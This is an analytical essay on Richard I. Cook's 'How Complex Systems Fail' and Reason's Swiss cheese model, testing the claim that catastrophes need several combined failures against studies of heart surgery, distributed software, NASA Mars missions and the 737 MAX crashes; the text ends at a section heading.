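# Richard I. Cook on latent failures, layered defenses and why catastrophe takes several faults

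## Cook's argument, from hazard to catastrophe

Richard I. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) is a short treatise on accidents in dangerous but well-protected systems such as hospitals, airlines and power stations. In eighteen numbered points, Cook, an anesthesiologist and safety researcher, tries to explain why such systems work nearly all the time although they are full of flaws, and why they occasionally fail disastrously. He argues that a disaster takes several small failures at once, and that many of those failures have already been in the system for a while without causing harm.

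Cook worked as a software engineer before he started medical school, which he chose partly because computers seemed likely to support clinical work one day, his colleagues recall in Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook* (2022). At Ohio State University, from 1987, he studied how physicians and machines behave during operating-room incidents. A year later he began working with David Woods, a researcher on human error, and they collaborated for over three decades. Cook founded the Cognitive Technologies Laboratory at the University of Chicago in 1996 and took a professorship in Stockholm in 2012. From about 2015 he studied failures in large software services. He died on August 31, 2022.

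Cook wrote the treatise for teaching. The first version filled two pages of card stock, for easy reference, and the text later ran to four pages. It never appeared as a journal article. The subtitle includes the phrase "New Understanding of Patient Safety", so Cook was writing for medicine, but people in other fields took it up too. In a Kitchen Soap post also called *How Complex Systems Fail*, the web engineer John Allspaw told his industry to treat it as required reading and wondered whether Cook had ever had websites in mind. Allspaw and Jesse Robbins reprinted it in their book *Web Operations* in 2010. In 2020 the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL ran it in its magazine *HindSight*, in an issue titled *Learning from Everyday Work*. According to a note there, Cook had corrected typos and left the substance alone.

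The treatise is four pages long, with two footnotes and little room for evidence. The evidence is in the longer works that Cook lists at the back of a booklet edition. The two that matter most here are *Operating at the Sharp End*, a book chapter by Cook and Woods (1994), and *A Tale of Two Stories*, a workshop report by Cook and Woods (1998).

### The first six points

Cook starts from the premise that transport, healthcare and power generation are hazardous by nature. People can sometimes change how often they are exposed to the hazard, but they cannot remove it from the process. Anesthesia is an example. Cook and Woods remark that the safest anesthetic is the one nobody gives, just as the safest airplane is the one that never leaves the ground.

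Because failure can do so much harm, people add defenses over the years. A defense is anything that stops a hazard from becoming an accident, and Cook counts training, work rules and certification as well as backup equipment. An anesthesia machine has several. It draws oxygen from the hospital's pipeline and switches automatically to its own cylinders if the pipeline fails. If oxygen pressure drops too low, another mechanism shuts off the nitrous oxide, which cannot support life. The machine runs on gas pressure, so it also keeps working during a power cut. With several different defenses, one can hold when another fails. Engineers call this defense in depth, and Cook calls it "a series of shields".

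The defenses work, as Cook himself says. Blood banks give a rough idea of how much they catch. Technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood so that the bank can choose compatible units for transfusion. Cook and Woods reported that, on some kinds of hard case, practicing technologists got close to half wrong. Yet few patients suffer for it, partly because staff test the chosen units against the patient's blood before a transfusion and catch many of the mismatches. Defenses are only part of the explanation, because some mismatched blood does no significant harm and some reactions go unrecognized.

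Cook argues that it takes a combination of failures to get past the defenses. In point 3, he writes that each small failure is "necessary to cause catastrophe but only the combination is sufficient to permit failure". If three failures, A, B and C, lie behind an accident, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so each is necessary. A alone would not have caused it, nor would A with B, so none of them is sufficient without the rest. A is necessary only to this accident, not to accidents in general, and D together with E might produce a different one.

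Dangerous combinations of flaws are hard to foresee because there are so many possible combinations. A hospital department with fifty small flaws (an invented figure) has 19,600 possible sets of three. Perhaps a handful of those could hurt someone, and nobody has time to check them all. Cook and Woods cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a large-scale example. The seals were brittle, the weather was unexpectedly cold, the boosters' design relied on the seals, and the roles of the contractor and NASA's engineers had changed. In Cook and Woods's view, none of these could have destroyed the shuttle alone.

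In his heading for point 3, Cook writes without qualification that "single point failures are not enough". But in their 1994 chapter, Cook and Woods acknowledge that some components have no backup, such as the containment building of a nuclear reactor and some of the piping inside an anesthesia machine, and that designers compensate by building them conservatively. Point 3 is therefore better read as a description of systems whose designers have already dealt with most of the single weak points than as a law about all systems.

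The small flaws that remain are latent failures, a term that Cook and Woods took from the psychologist James Reason. A latent failure is present in the system but does no visible harm until it combines with others. Their examples include a burned-out indicator bulb on a rarely used control panel, a checklist that went out of date when someone modified the equipment, and a fault in an emergency generator. Latent failures can also occur in the boardroom. Since none of them can cause an accident by itself, the people running the system treat them as minor and keep operating.

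Cook gives two reasons why people don't fix every latent flaw. The main one is cost. The other is that before an accident it is difficult to see how a particular flaw might contribute to one. Cook ranks cost first, but the lack of foresight looks like the deeper problem. A richer hospital could replace every bulb and would still have to guess which of its many oddities to spend money on next. The flaws also keep changing as technology and work organization change, and even efforts to remove flaws change which ones are present.

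It follows that the system always runs in degraded mode, meaning that some of its parts or defenses are already broken during normal operation. It keeps going because it has so much redundancy and because people make it go. After a disaster, investigators nearly always find earlier near misses, which Cook calls "proto-accidents". But if flaws are there every day, finding them on the day before the accident is weak evidence that somebody should have seen the disaster coming, because an inspector could have found some on any quiet day too.

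Point 6, the last step in his argument, is that catastrophe is "always just around the corner". Cook means that catastrophe is always possible, and he gives no rate of accidents. Reading the phrase as a forecast would be hard to reconcile with his insistence that the defenses work. His emphasis was different in a 2013 talk, where, according to Miller (2013) in *The Experience*, he was amazed that spectacular failures, like that of a government website then in the news, do not happen more often.

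### A near miss in cardiac surgery

Cook and Woods describe one case, a coronary bypass operation, in both of their longer works, and it illustrates most of the chain. Anesthesiologists in such operations need fast-acting drugs to adjust blood pressure, and these drugs can also do harm quickly. The drug here was sodium nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure. The defenses between the drug and the patient were a computerized controller that metered the flow by counting drops, the controller's alarms, some valves on the tubing, and the anesthesia team.

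The team had set up five of these controllers before the operation and assembled one in a way that would let the drug run freely. Nothing happened, because a valve further down the line was closed.

Then the patient's blood pressure rose and a practitioner started the controller. It sounded an alarm because nothing was flowing. Someone found the closed valve and opened it, and the drug began to pour in. According to Cook and Woods (1994), the controller then gave the same alarm again, because it counted drops and the drug was now flowing in a continuous stream. By now the pressure was falling, so the practitioner switched the controller off, which cut the power but left the drug running. When the team searched for the cause, they saw that the controller was off and looked elsewhere. The controller's sensor hid the chamber where they might have seen the flow, and a foil cover that protected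 the drug from light hid the emptying bag.

Systolic pressure went from above 160 to below 60. The team gave the right drugs to bring it back up and put the patient on bypass quickly. They noticed the empty nitroprusside bag only when they went to prepare another infusion. The patient suffered no lasting harm. (The two accounts differ on whether anyone restarted the controller after opening the valve.)

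Real cases are messier than point 3's "each necessary, only together sufficient", and this one fits only in part. The misassembly and the open valve fit well, because the drug could not have run freely into the patient without both, and opening a valve is an ordinary thing to do. When the researchers watched the controllers in normal use, they saw other misassemblies, and Cook and Woods report that these delivered no unintended drug because the other conditions were missing. That is about as direct as evidence of a latent failure gets. The misleading alarm, the "off" switch and the foil fit less well. They did not start the flow but kept the team from finding it, and if one of them had been absent, the team might or might not have found it sooner.

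The case is also an ordinary example of a system running in degraded mode. Many clinicians already thought these controllers were quirky, and some had worked out their own precautions, but surgery went on. The manufacturer and senior practitioners first blamed the incident on operator error. Three more misadministrations occurred while the researchers were still studying the controllers, again with no lasting harm.

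All four were near misses. Cook and Woods also discuss a Florida surgeon who amputated the wrong leg. Hospitals know that this mistake is a risk with paired limbs and have a variety of defenses against it, but in this case every one broke down or proved ineffective. Public information about the case comes mostly from news reports and a hearing officer's document giving the grounds for revoking the surgeon's license, so it is enough to illustrate Cook's argument but not to test it.

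### People as a source of safety

In the bypass operation, the last defense was a group of people, which Cook thinks is usual. Practitioners, his word for those who operate the system directly, such as clinicians, pilots and on-call engineers, block most of what the designed defenses let through. According to Cook and Woods, the more delicate and important a system is, the more often its owners put a person at the final links in the chain, because conditions vary too much for anything less flexible.

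In point 9 of the treatise, Cook says that practitioners do productive work and defend against failure at the same time, and that outsiders notice the production on quiet days and the defense after an accident. In 1994, Cook and Woods described a weekend at a large hospital when the two jobs conflicted. The anesthesiologist in charge had a team of four, including herself, and five emergency operations waiting. Surgeons were complaining about the delay. The general rule was to keep someone free for a trauma case, and trauma bad enough for immediate surgery came in once or twice a week. She committed everybody, partly to have people free again by late evening, when trauma was more likely. No trauma case came, and colleagues thought the day typical. If one had come while the whole team was busy, they would probably have judged the same decision very differently.

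Much of the defending consists of small adjustments. In point 12, Cook lists several kinds, including moving scarce resources to where demand will be high, preparing a way to retreat, and arranging to notice changes early. One clinician in the infusion study used a check of this last kind that had not come with the machine. After setting up the controllers in the morning, before the patient arrived, the clinician ran them all at a high rate into a garbage pail for several minutes and trusted them only if no alarm sounded. Adjustments like these are what Cook means in point 17 when he writes that people "continuously create safety", though he adds that most of the time this amounts to picking a well-rehearsed routine.

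Surveys of anesthetic incidents attribute between 70 and 82 percent of them to human error, which seems to contradict Cook's claim that people are the main source of safety. Cook and Woods answer that somebody is always near an accident and available to blame, while nobody examines the days on which people kept things running. They also cite an experiment in which Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave two groups of anesthesiologists the same case descriptions, with bad or neutral endings assigned at random. The raters consistently called the care substandard when the ending was bad, although the care was identical. This seriously weakens the 70 percent figure, but Cook offers no count of the accidents that practitioners prevented. His "mostly" and "usually" rest on close observation of skilled people at work, which is good evidence that they prevent some accidents but weaker evidence of what share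 they prevent.

Cook later drew a practical lesson from this for engineers, in a talk that Pendleton (2013) took notes on in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He said that developers design for reliability, with layers, redundancy and defense in depth, but want resilience, which means quick recovery, recognition of abnormal situations and the capacity to adapt. In the treatise, that resilience comes mostly from people.

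Operators can do so only if they know what failure looks like, which is the subject of point 18, the last and the one Allspaw loved most. They need to recognize what Cook calls the "edge of the envelope", where performance starts to deteriorate and becomes hard to predict or recover, and to know whether their own actions are moving the system toward it. Cook does not spell out that defenses that stop nearly everything also deprive people of practice, and that people may not notice what they have failed to learn. Sarter and Woods found this among airline pilots, in simulator work that the 1994 chapter describes. The pilots could make the cockpit automation work on typical flights, but the gaps in their understanding appeared only when the researchers put them through abnormal situations. "I never knew that I did not know this," one of them said afterwards.

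## How Cook's account compares with Reason's Swiss cheese model

James Reason, from whom Cook and Woods took the term latent failure, also created the Swiss cheese model, one of the most popular pictures in safety work. Each defense is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. The defenses include alarms, automatic shutdowns, surgeons, pilots and written procedures. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice stops the hazard. The holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", as Reason (2000) wrote in *Human error*, a *British Medical Journal* article. An accident occurs when holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through them all.

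The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the patient or the machinery, and it takes effect almost at once. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition, Reason's later name for a latent failure, starts with designers, managers or the people who write procedures. It may provoke errors, as understaffing does, or weaken a defense directly, as when an alarm goes off so often that nobody trusts it. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one by one, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

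The cheese image was a late addition to the model. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) reconstruct the model's history in *Good and bad reasons*, partly from conversations with Reason. In 1987, Reason was struggling with *Human Error* (1990) when a house guest, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub. Reason added the holes, and Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, suggested the cheese in the early 1990s.

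In the 1990 version, only the last plane represents defenses. The others represent senior decision-makers, line managers, the preconditions of good work (such as skilled staff and reliable equipment) and the work itself. A bad decision at the top can lead to poor training, then an ill-prepared operator, then an unsafe act. Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, reduced the basic elements to hazards, defenses and losses. By 2000 the drawing showed only slices and an arrow, although the text around it still discussed managers. Most critics have focused on this simplest drawing.

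*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) uses evidence from American nuclear power. An industry institute had analyzed 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes, or about two per event. By Reason's reading, people had created at least 92 percent of the causes, but operators had initiated only about 8 percent. That is far below the 70 to 82 percent attributed to human error in surveys of anesthetic incidents. But the 8 percent seems to include only failures to follow procedures and to leave out lack of knowledge and miscommunication, some of which must have been the operators' own. The data show that many causes originate upstream of the operators, but the share depends on who classifies them.

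### What Cook took from Reason

Cook's treatise doesn't mention Reason or the Swiss cheese model, but it clearly draws on Reason's work. In the 1990 paper, Reason describes the causes of a disaster as "each one necessary but singly insufficient", which is Cook's point 3 almost word for word. The 1994 chapter by Cook and Woods has a section on "the latent failure model" that cites Reason throughout. The chapter also borrows Reason's term "sharp end" for where practitioners work, and uses "blunt end" for where managers, regulators and suppliers decide what practitioners have to work with. Reason wrote the foreword to the book containing the chapter, Bogner's *Human Error in Medicine* (1994). One of the posters in Cook (2015), *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, includes a drawing of latent failures, triggers and defenses credited as "Modified from Reason, 1990".

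Besides Reason, Cook and Woods credit Barry Turner, who studied how disasters incubate, and the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small failures in complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually interact in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, steps must follow a fixed order with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow's chart of industries left out the operating room, which Cook and Woods would place somewhere between aircraft and nuclear plants.

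Cook changed two things when he borrowed from Reason. For Reason, a latent failure is a human decision or action, whereas Cook and Woods also count plain faults like a burned-out bulb. More importantly, the treatise leaves out active failures. In point 10 Cook calls all practitioner actions gambles, and in point 11 he warns that hindsight heavily biases the labels "error" and "violation", the words Reason uses to define an active failure. If a trauma case had come in on the weekend when the anesthesiologist committed her whole team, an investigator using Reason's scheme might well have recorded her decision as an active failure.

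This difference is smaller than it looks, because Reason did not want to blame operators either. In *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* (1999), Woods and Cook approvingly quote Reason's line that operators are merely "adding the final garnish to a lethal brew".

### Defenses that fail together

Layers of defense are attractive because together they can miss far fewer hazards than any one of them would alone. Suppose a hospital has four independent defenses and each misses one hazard in ten. The chance that all four miss the same hazard is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If the hospital faces 100 hazards a year, it can expect one accident a century.

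| State of the four defenses | Hazards that get through | Accidents at 100 hazards a year |
|---|---|---|
| All working, independent | 1 in 10,000 | one a century |
| One silently out of action | 1 in 1,000 | one a decade |
| Two silently out of action | 1 in 100 | one a year |
| All working, but one shared condition disables all four 1% of the time | about 1 in 100 | about one a year |

The second and third rows quantify Cook's degraded mode. A hospital that loses one defense runs ten times the risk, but on average a decade will pass before an accident reveals the loss. Near misses could reveal it sooner, but only if someone is looking for them.

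The last row shows a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several defenses at once. The shared condition alone lets through 1 percent of hazards, and ordinary misses add only about another 0.01 percent. Making each defense ten times better would therefore change almost nothing, and a fifth defense wouldn't help much if the same condition disabled it too. The hospital would do better to add a defense that the shared condition doesn't disable, or to make that condition rarer.

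Woods, Dekker and Cook describe a real example, United Airlines Flight 232, in *Behind Human Error*. In 1989 the DC-10's center engine broke up and its fragments cut all three nearby hydraulic lines, so the crew could no longer move the plane's control surfaces. Having three lines gave little protection against damage that could reach them all. The crew worked out how to steer with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, where more than 180 people survived the landing.

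The common cause can also be a management decision. A budget cut may leave staff tired, training inadequate and alarms unrepaired, which opens holes in three slices at once. Reason allows for this in his text, where he traces both errors and weak defenses to decisions by top management. The drawing doesn't show it, and the engineer Nancy Leveson, for one, objects that the model assumes independent barriers. Her objection seems unfair to Reason's theory, but it is a natural way to interpret the drawing.

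### Do more defenses help?

Someone looking at the Swiss cheese drawing will probably want to plug a hole or add a slice, and plugging seems to come first. Thomas Perneger showed the drawing, without any text, to health professionals who were comfortable using it and asked them what it meant. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, most thought that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier.

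Cook doubts both remedies. In point 14 he argues that new technology tends to remove small, frequent failures that people understand but make possible rare, large ones that they don't. Because the large ones are rare, several more changes may follow before the first accident, making it hard to tell what the technology contributed. In point 15 he adds that post-accident fixes usually make the system more complex and tightly coupled, which allows more latent failures and makes a developing accident harder to spot.

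Cook and Woods describe the result as a cycle. After an accident, investigators blame human error, and managers respond with rules, automation and sanctions. A quiet period follows, since accidents are rare anyway, and the managers credit their program. Then another accident happens, apparently unrelated to the last, and the cycle starts again. The quiet period is weak evidence that the program worked, because a hospital with a steady rate of one accident a decade has about a 60 percent chance of going five years without one even if the program achieves nothing.

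They also give an example from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures, and managers at one plant ordered staff to follow theirs to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so workers could be at fault whether or not they followed them. They coped by working covertly, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". As a result, procedures that were meant to control the work hid it from managers.

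Cook and Woods say that repairing the flaws behind the last accident helps little, because that exact combination is unlikely to recur. In the fifty-flaw department imagined earlier, with its 19,600 possible sets of three, this is a bit too pessimistic. Fixing three flaws removes 3,385 of the sets, or 17 percent, because each flaw also belonged to many other combinations. But if the fixes introduce three new flaws, the department has as many possible sets as before, and a fourth new flaw gives it more. Adding a whole layer of defense can also make things worse. A fifth independent defense should cut the share of hazards that get through the hospital's defenses from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. But if it complicates the work so much that the other four each miss two hazards in ten, the share rises to 1.6 in 10,000.

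Cook's warning depends on how many flaws a typical fix adds, and he gives no figures for that. It takes a lot of added complexity to cancel out a good defense. Cook and Woods report that backup components and safety procedures had largely removed or buffered the single points of failure in anesthesia, so they evidently accept that added defenses can work.

Reason gave a similar warning before Cook did, though the Swiss cheese image doesn't convey it. In the 1990 paper, Reason wrote that elaborate defenses make a system opaque to the people who run it, and that the remaining problems would not be solved by "still more 'engineering fixes'".

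### Change, people and foresight

The holes in Reason's model move, but the drawing doesn't show why they would move one way more than another. To explain this, Cook used a second picture on the 2015 posters, adapted from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. It shows a system's operation as a moving point. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the point toward the boundary where accidents happen. Rules and policies mark a safety margin in front of that boundary. When people cross into the margin a few times and nothing bad happens, crossing comes to seem normal, and the margin shrinks even though the accident boundary hasn't moved. If this is right, holes open where a defense is expensive or inconvenient, rather than at random.

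The two also seem to differ over people, though here too Reason's text covers more than the drawing does. In the drawing, a surgeon would be one more slice with holes, while Cook describes practitioners who keep rearranging the slices. But Reason called human adaptation one of a system's most important safeguards, and the 1990 paper describes what researchers saw among air traffic controllers. When one controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered silently behind, pointed at danger spots, and left when the load eased. This defense is hard to draw as a slice because it exists only while somebody needs it.

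Cook and Reason disagree mainly about foresight. Reason thought that organizations could find and remedy latent conditions before an accident, and he hoped for general indicators of a system's health, like a blood pressure reading. He advised working on types of failure, such as poor training, instead of on each unsafe act that results. He also admitted that his approach would fail if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect. Cook doubts that people can spot dangerous flaws in advance, and he comes close to saying that they can do little better than identify them in retrospect.

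Reason has the stronger argument here, up to a point. An inspector can see that nobody trusts an alarm without knowing which accident the alarm will be part of. But Reason also needed evidence that organizations with fewer such flaws have fewer accidents, and the 1990 paper offers only a little. It cites a comparison of otherwise similar companies, in which top managers' concern for safety best distinguished the safe companies from the unsafe ones, followed by an effective safety information system. This gives Reason some support, but a company's concern for safety doesn't measure how many latent failures it has.

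### Criticisms of the picture

The most common practical complaint is that the model is vague and offers no method for deciding what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. Reason had conceded early on that the terms of the theory were "unacceptably vague", and Perneger's survey suggests that the Swiss cheese image did not fix this. Only about half of the respondents correctly read the arrow as a path toward an accident, and only 30 percent identified an active error as one of the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that looseness is part of the model's value, because engineers, managers and regulators can all use the same drawing in their discussions. However, they may leave those discussions with different ideas of what they agreed on.

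Other critics object that the model is too linear. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, classed it as "complex linear", meaning that it adds latent conditions and unsafe acts together along a path and misses feedback between causes and effects. Sidney Dekker argued that it encourages people to check the parts of a system one by one and neglect the whole. Cook came to share some of these criticisms. In *Behind Human Error*, he, Woods and their colleagues group the latent failure model with older chain-of-events models, which they say lack a language for gradual adaptation and are ill-suited to explaining organizational factors. The second criticism is odd, because Reason's theory starts with decisions by senior management. Cook and his co-authors had become dissatisfied with barriers as a picture of how systems work, but they kept Reason's account of causes and still described accidents as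 having several contributors, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient".

Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the model does consider the whole system, because it includes senior decision-makers, and that critics have mostly ignored the versions before 2000. A 1995 version had two-way arrows between the organization, the workplace and the defenses, but it never caught on. They add that some critics had reputations to make or consulting services to sell. Reason and Wreathall also sold consulting services, through a firm they ran together. None of this settles whether accidents follow a straight path.

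Reason replied in *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents*, a 2006 report for EUROCONTROL with Hollnagel and Jean Paries. As Larouzee and Le Coze quote it, Reason granted that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and said that it was never meant to be a scientific model of that kind. This protects the model from most of its critics, but in 1990 Reason had named a finding that would refute the theory. The model cannot show that accidents need several failures if no finding could count against it.

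## Does catastrophe always need several failures?

Cook's treatise gives no data for point 3, and Reason ended up defending a model that no finding could refute. Researchers can still check some of the claim's consequences. If small flaws combine to cause catastrophes, they should be common even when nothing goes wrong, and there should be more of them, or worse mixtures, when something does. The most useful evidence comes from heart surgery and software.

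### Small failures in heart surgery

The arterial switch is an operation on babies born with the heart's two main arteries attached the wrong way round. De Leval and colleagues (2000), in *Human factors and cardiac surgery*, studied 243 of these operations by 21 surgeons. A human factors researcher watched each operation and wrote a report. From the reports, the team identified major events, which could have killed the patient, and minor events, which were failures nobody would expect to do serious harm on their own. The minor events are close to what Cook had in mind. About 16 babies died (6.6 percent), and about a quarter of the operations ended in a death or a near miss.

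After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found that deaths were closely related to both major events and the total number of minor ones. When surgeons and their colleagues compensated properly for a major event, the risk of death fell sharply. Reason was one of the researchers, so this wasn't a test by a skeptic. But the design is good because it covers both operations that went well and those that didn't.

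The minor events matter most for point 3. Bhat (2016), in *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*, explains that teams usually don't notice them and so don't correct them. In a later analysis, the same group concluded that uncorrected minor events make it harder for a team to recover from a major one. Failures combine here much as Cook describes, but this doesn't show that each one was necessary. Suppose fifteen small distractions each add a tenth of a percentage point to a baby's risk of death. Together they add 1.5 points, and removing any one still leaves 1.4, so a baby who died could easily have died without that particular distraction.

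Causation may also run the other way. An operation that is going badly tends to last longer, which leaves more time for things to go wrong. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a systematic review, includes a study in which minor problems were associated with both disrupted tasks and the length of the operation. Observers may also write different reports after watching a baby die than after watching a routine success. These explanations are hard to separate with only 16 deaths.

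### What investigators find when nothing has gone wrong

Most evidence for multiple failures is weaker than this, because it comes only from accidents. McCulloch and Catchpole, in *A three-dimensional model of error and safety in surgical health care microsystems*, complain that existing models of harm come mainly from theory and from the analysis of individual incidents. An investigator who looks for flaws after a death finds several, but might also have found several the day before.

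In surgery, catastrophe always needs several failures. Researchers used checklists and video recordings to study 24 successful heart operations on children and counted 366 failures, or about 15 per operation. In seven of the riskier cases, small failures accumulated until they threatened the patient. Paul Barach and colleagues observed another 102 children's heart operations, and *Depicting adverse events in cardiac theatre* reports a median of 18.3 minor events per case, with a range from 2 to 54. Bhat gives an average of 15.3 for the same patients.

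This strongly supports points 4 and 5, that flaws are always present and that systems run in degraded mode. It also makes accident reports much weaker evidence for point 3. Suppose investigators find three or more flaws in 95 of 100 fatal operations. If 95 of 100 uneventful operations also had three or more, the count wouldn't distinguish the fatal operations from the uneventful ones. If only 50 did, the flaws would be nearly twice as common in the fatal cases and would start to look like part of the explanation. Accident investigations alone supply only the figure for fatal operations. Cook uses much the same reasoning against people who say that somebody should have seen a disaster coming, but it also applies to Cook's own claim.

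Barach's study also quantifies how much trouble practitioners block, which Cook did not. According to Bhat, there was slightly more than one major event per operation, and the teams compensated for 90 percent of them. Some of the events would have ended harmlessly anyway, so 90 percent isn't the share of deaths the teams prevented.

The number of causes found also depends on how hard people look. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* covers 2,563 near misses and adverse events around surgery, and the median number of recorded causes was one. That is weak evidence that most of the incidents had a single cause, because busy staff filling in a form probably stop at the obvious one. A year-long public inquiry would find more in almost any of them. Big accidents get big inquiries, so they would appear to have more causes than small ones even if they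 didn't. The count also depends on how failures are defined. In another study from the systematic review, a panel went through recordings of ten highly complex operations and agreed on only one deviation every 79 minutes.

Some inquiries do look at successes. After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander in 1999, the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team reviewed three successful missions alongside the failures. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the two lost spacecraft had inexperienced managers, inadequate margins and excessive risks, while two of the successful missions had none of these problems. The third success, Deep Space 1, also started with an inexperienced manager and thin margins, but senior managers stepped in to help, and the project cut its goals and delayed the launch. The sample is tiny, and the assessors knew which missions had failed when they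 judged whose margins were adequate, but the comparison is still more informative than a study of failures alone.

### How many faults it takes to bring down software

Software engineers can often replay a failure step by step. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic because they kept all or most users from using the system normally.

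Of the 198 failures, 77 percent needed more than one input event, usually two or three. An event isn't a fault, so this figure doesn't support point 3. In one case the events were uploading a file, adding to it and connecting another machine, all of which the system is supposed to allow. In that order, they exposed a bug that left the data with too few copies. The figure shows that a latent flaw often needs an unusual sequence of ordinary actions to trigger it, rather like the closed valve that somebody opened in the bypass operation.

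Yuan and colleagues have better evidence for Cook in the 48 catastrophic cases. In 92 percent of these, an initial fault caused an error that didn't have to be serious. The software detected the error, but the code that should have handled it was also faulty. These cases therefore involved at least two faults, the second in what the researchers call the last line of defense. Only 25 percent of the failures that weren't catastrophic involved bad error handling. Whether a fault became a catastrophe seems to have depended largely on whether this defense worked, as Cook would expect.

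Four catastrophic failures didn't fit the pattern. In three of them, servers mistakenly sent fatal errors that shut down all the client programs. The clients had responded correctly, so these three look like single faults. Four in 48 is a small share, but Cook allows no exceptions in his heading for point 3.

The researchers admit that their sample is skewed, because they never saw the errors that software caught and handled properly. But they also looked for flaws in working systems, using Aspirator, a program they wrote to check code for three simple mistakes in error handling. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine widely used systems. Most of these would count as latent failures in Cook's sense, and people were relying on the systems every day.

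Aspirator also supports Reason over Cook on foresight, at least in software, where people can find many latent failures beforehand. Trivial mistakes caused 35 percent of the catastrophic failures. Some error handlers only wrote a message to a log, and one that took down a cluster of 4,000 machines contained little more than a "TODO" comment. Developers can see that an empty error handler is a bad idea without predicting a particular accident. Yuan and colleagues calculate that developers would have prevented over 30 percent of the catastrophic failures by running Aspirator and fixing what it found.

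### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson objects that some accidents involve no broken part. Each component meets its specification, and the accident comes from how the components interact. The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect landing, so that the software could shut off the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention it, according to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of a paper by Leveson. The software probably mistook the signal for a landing and stopped the engines about 40 meters up. The lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*.

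This account is a reconstruction. The review board found "compelling evidence" of an early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

Cook could fairly reply that a failure doesn't have to be a broken part. In point 16 of his treatise, he says that safety is a characteristic of systems and "not of their components", which is nearly Leveson's view. The gap in the requirements fits the definition of a latent failure well, since it did no harm until the landing. Other defenses had failed too. Reviewers blamed inadequate software testing, according to Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000), and the two Mars missions were underfunded by about 30 percent. Engineers had also required the software to protect against premature touchdown signals in general, so whether it "worked as specified"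 depends on which requirement is meant.

Leveson's objection is more damaging to the usual way of looking for latent failures. A technician who tested the sensors would have found them behaving as expected, and a programmer who checked the code against the detailed requirements could have passed it. Somebody had to compare the sensors' behavior with the code to find the problem.

Tom Young, who led the independent assessment, could agree with Cook on everything that happened to the lander and still count fewer failures. In a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews, Young said that "just one mistake can be catastrophic to a mission", which seems to contradict Cook, but he added that experienced oversight, sufficient testing and independent analysis can prevent mistakes. Young counts the mistake and treats the missing checks as the conditions in which somebody made it, while Cook would count the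 missing checks as failures too.

### One sensor and the risk of an untestable claim

The same problem of counting arises with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when it seemed too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle. Bad readings set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

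A defender of Cook can point out that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. For example, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The evening before the crash, the same plane flew with the same bad sensor, and MCAS also pushed the nose down. The crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. So the sensor fault and MCAS's design weren't enough to cause a crash.

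The extra failure the next morning may have been that the second crew didn't do what the first had done. Cook could hardly be comfortable with this explanation, because he warns in point 8 that hindsight distorts such judgments, and "operator error" was also the first explanation for the runaway infusion in the bypass operation. De Leval's results raise the same difficulty. Bhat says that a single major event can kill a patient if the team doesn't compensate for it. This agrees with point 3 only if the lack of compensation counts as a second failure.

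The other possible answer is that the second failure was the missing backup. If MCAS had compared two sensors, it could have detected that they disagreed, so the lack of a comparison was a latent failure. This is reasonable for the 737 MAX, but a similar answer could be given for any accident, because some further device could always have stopped it and the absence of that device can always be counted as the second failure. Point 3 would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about accidents from it.

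To avoid this, an operator could list, before any accident, the defenses that a system is supposed to have and the standard that each must meet. Investigators would then count only departures from the list, both after accidents and on uneventful days. A catastrophe with a single departure would refute point 3 for that system. On this test, reliance on one sensor is a latent failure if the design rules called for two. If the rules allowed one, the sensor was a single point of failure, and Cook would have to accept it as an exception.

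### One wave and many failed defenses

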